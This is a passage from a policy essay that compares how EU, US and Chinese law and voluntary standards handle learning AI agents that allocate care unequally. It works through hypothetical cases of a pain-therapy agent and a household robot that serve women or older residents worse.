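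The AI Act originally applied its high-risk duties directly to machinery. The European Parliament and Council have since removed most of these duties for machinery and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published by EUROGIP, a French body that studies risks at work, says the aim is to reorganise the duties so that manufacturers don't have to go through two assessments. Whether the protection stays the same will depend on what the Commission writes. Until it adds those requirements, the Machinery Regulation's basic safety requirements will apply from January 2027, but the AI Act's specific duties on biased data and feedback loops will not.

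Some home robots may fall outside the Machinery Regulation. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that are covered by the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum with a wireless connection fits that description, but a humanoid that carries laundry is harder to classify. Under the radio rules, the manufacturer can assess ordinary safety itself. The Omnibus adds that an outside assessment required only because of radio interference does not make a product high-risk. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to call their robots appliances.

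### Compensation for injuries

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring the new Product Liability Directive into national law. Under it, an injured person can claim from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that anybody was careless. The directive treats software as a product and requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. If a defect came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer can no longer escape liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the sale.

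Ada could not inspect a neural network herself, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. In very complex cases, Ada may need to show only that a defect was likely.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination and breaches of privacy are not by themselves grounds for a claim. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make other claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

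### The United States: approving the plan for change

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a new application when a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, a statute has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

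Under the FDA's guidance, completed in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the maker should describe each planned change, explain how it will develop and test the change, and assess the benefits and risks. Changes may happen automatically and may differ between clinics or patients. For example, the maker of the pain agent could propose to update the agent's predictions every week from each clinic's own records. It would explain how it would test an update, including on women separately, and when it would return to the previous version. The device must keep its intended use, so an agent approved to choose between kinds of therapy session could not start adjusting drug doses as it learned.

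These plans matter only for medical devices. Congress excluded some decision support software in 2016, on four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information about patients or in general.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can review the reasons independently and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A neural network policy will often fail the last condition. The diuretic policy that Lee and colleagues studied would do better, since it sorted patients into 60 types that a doctor could look up. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to some tools that offer only one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. An agent that assigns treatment without a professional's decision still doesn't meet the conditions.

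A different law, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers discrimination. A 2024 rule by the Department of Health and Human Services applies it to "patient care decision support tools", which include tools for allocating resources. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and clinics that receive the department's money have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use measures of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity but did not remove the general duty on decision tools.

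The duty to search depends on what the tool measures. An agent that never receives a patient's sex can still treat women worse based on their answers about pain, as the clinical studies showed. In that case the general ban on discrimination still applies to the clinic, but the duty to search may not.

### China's rules and the voluntary standards

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require online services to take older people's needs into account. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to prevent discrimination by age, sex and health, among other grounds. Both deal mainly with online services and generated content, so they could apply to what a robot tells Ada but hardly to how it shares its help, such as how long she waits for a glass of water.

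The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules in December 2025 that come closer to covering companion robots. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Providers would have to help older users name an emergency contact and could not offer services that imitate those users' relatives. The service would also have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A robot that only fetches and cleans would probably fall outside the draft.

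Manufacturers anywhere can also follow technical standards. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers the safety of personal care robots, including mobile servant robots like Ada's. It deals with collisions and with hazards from a robot's wrong decisions. But its purpose is to prevent injury, so a robot that served Ada last every day could still comply with it.

IEEE 7003, published in January 2025, is a standard on algorithmic bias. Developers who follow it keep a "bias profile", a record of whom the system affects, which groups might fare worse and what the developers did about it. They also watch for changes after release. This is much closer to what Ada needs, but the standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

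### A pain agent that reallocates therapists' time

Suppose a public health service in an EU country buys the pain agent from a private company and uses it to divide therapists' time among patients. After a year, women are getting fewer live sessions than men and recovering less well.

The agent is probably high-risk for two reasons. It allocates a limited public service, much like the home-care agent in the Commission's example. If the company intends it to choose treatment, it is also likely to be a medical device of a class that needs outside assessment. Calling it a scheduling tool instead could take it out of the device rules, but it would still allocate a public service. A private clinic acting only for itself might avoid the public-service entry too.

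Once the duties apply, the main obligations in the public service would be:

| Who | What they must do | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Check the data for bias, limit feedback loops and describe the permitted changes | Regulators |
| The company | Explain the agent's accuracy and limits | The health service |
| The health service | Assess the effect on patients' rights, give trained staff the power to override the agent, and keep its logs for at least six months | Regulators |
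| The health service | Tell patients that it uses the agent and, on request, explain its role in a decision that significantly affects them | Patients |

The oversight need not cancel the time saved. Spending two minutes on each weekly decision for 168 patients would take a therapist 5.6 hours a week. Weekly 45-minute sessions for everyone would take 126 hours, and the agent in the trial used less than half that therapist time. But two minutes may be too short to notice a pattern across patients, so somebody would also have to compare the groups.

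None of these duties sets a maximum gap between women and men. A woman could complain to a regulator, which can fine a company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms, but the AI Act gives her no damages. She could also rely on the EU's ban on sex discrimination in services, but she would have to know that other patients were getting more sessions. Data protection law gives people rights against fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, including the right to have a person review the decision. A court would have to decide whether replacing a therapist with a recording for a week counts as a significant effect.

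In the United States, the FDA would probably have authority over the agent if it chose treatment by itself, although Congress has excluded software for administrative support, such as appointment scheduling, from that authority. A clinic with federal health funding would have duties under Section 1557. Questions about how far pain limits someone's activities may well count as measures of disability, so the duty to search could apply even if the agent never received the patient's sex. But the department's rule does not apply to Veterans Affairs programmes, where the original trial took place.

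Europe's AI Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. A genuine trial of the pain agent could qualify, but a clinic couldn't rely on the exemption for ordinary care.

### A robot that serves one resident worse

Now suppose Ben buys the robot in January 2027. Its microphone often misses Ada's voice, it learns to wait outside Ben's door, and she ends up waiting nine minutes for help where he waits three. What EU law can do for her depends on how the robot harms her:

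| What happens to Ada | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The robot knocks her over and breaks her hip | The manufacturer pays damages if the robot was defective, even if it learned the behaviour after the sale. |
| The robot's learned behaviour makes it physically unsafe | The manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall it. |
| The maker keeps recordings of her | The maker must tell her and give her a copy of her data on request. |
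| The robot cannot understand soft speech, though the seller promised it could | The seller must repair or replace it or, failing that, refund some or all of the price. This claim belongs to Ben, who bought it. |
| She waits three times as long as Ben | Probably nobody. |

The last row shows the kind of unfairness that learning agents are especially likely to produce. Under the AI Act, the robot's choice of whom to serve is a matter of convenience, not safety. The Act's duty on feedback loops fits what happened to Ada almost exactly, but it applies only to high-risk systems. A claim under the Product Liability Directive requires an injury or other listed damage.

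Anti-discrimination law does not fill the gap either. EU directives ban race and sex discrimination in the sale of goods and services, but their protection against age and disability discrimination covers only work. Some countries' own laws go further, but even there Ada would have to show that the maker treated her worse by supplying a machine that serves Ben better. The EU's accessibility law applies to a list of products that includes smartphones and ticket machines but not household robots.

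Her right to a copy of her data may be her most useful tool. If the maker stores the time of each request and each delivery, she could work out the difference in waiting time herself. But the log won't contain the requests the microphone missed, and the maker doesn't have to give her Ben's records.

Ada's legal position would be stronger if waiting put her in danger. If the maker advertised that the robot could hear calls for help after a fall, it would have given the robot a safety purpose, and a failure to hear Ada could then endanger her life. The law may therefore require the robot to hear her when she has fallen but not when she wants a glass of water, although both depend on the same microphone and training data.

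An American buyer would have less legal protection before an accident. Household robots do not need approval before they go on sale in the United States. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against hazardous products, and injured people can sue under state law, but neither route suits a complaint about slow service.

### Too heavy or too weak

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo thinks the Omnibus did not solve this, because its changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. The consultancy Donawa reports that MedTech Europe, a medical device industry association, wants the AI requirements built into the medical device rules so that companies can avoid overlapping assessments. Machinery makers have already won such a change.

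The European Parliament and Council accept part of the criticism, acknowledging that compliance has cost more than they expected, largely because the standards are late. They have told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where other product laws already give equal protection, so that it can limit duplicate duties.

Heavy rules could lead makers to switch off learning after the sale to avoid a new assessment. In the pain programme, patients' results improved as the agent gained experience, and they would have missed that improvement if learning had been switched off. Makers could reduce the loss by retraining the agent centrally and testing each new version before release, but patients would then wait longer for improvements. Regulators could reasonably address this problem by approving plans for change in advance, provided they don't demand an exact description of every policy the agent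 might learn.

People who think the rules are too weak can point to the same provisions. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, described the wider package of proposals, which included the Omnibus, as a major rollback of digital protections. High-risk products have an extra year to comply, and models already on sale may never have to. Many providers will assess themselves against limits they wrote. The European Parliament and Council also dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring systems after sale, and asked the Commission for a voluntary one by September 2027. That gives companies flexibility but will make their records harder to compare.

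The complaint that regulation is too burdensome is strongest for the pain agent, whose maker may have to comply with device law, the AI Act and data protection law at once. It is much weaker for the household robot, because no rule requires its maker even to measure whether older residents wait longer. Requiring the maker to test the robot with people who speak softly or use walking frames, and to publish the results by group, would cost far less than a full high-risk assessment.

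The Commission could introduce something like this when it writes the new AI requirements for machinery, which must reflect the Act's provisions on data and feedback loops. But the European Parliament and Council describe these as health and safety requirements, and the requirements will apply only to AI that already counts as high-risk. Under the present text, a robot could meet all of them and still leave Ada waiting.
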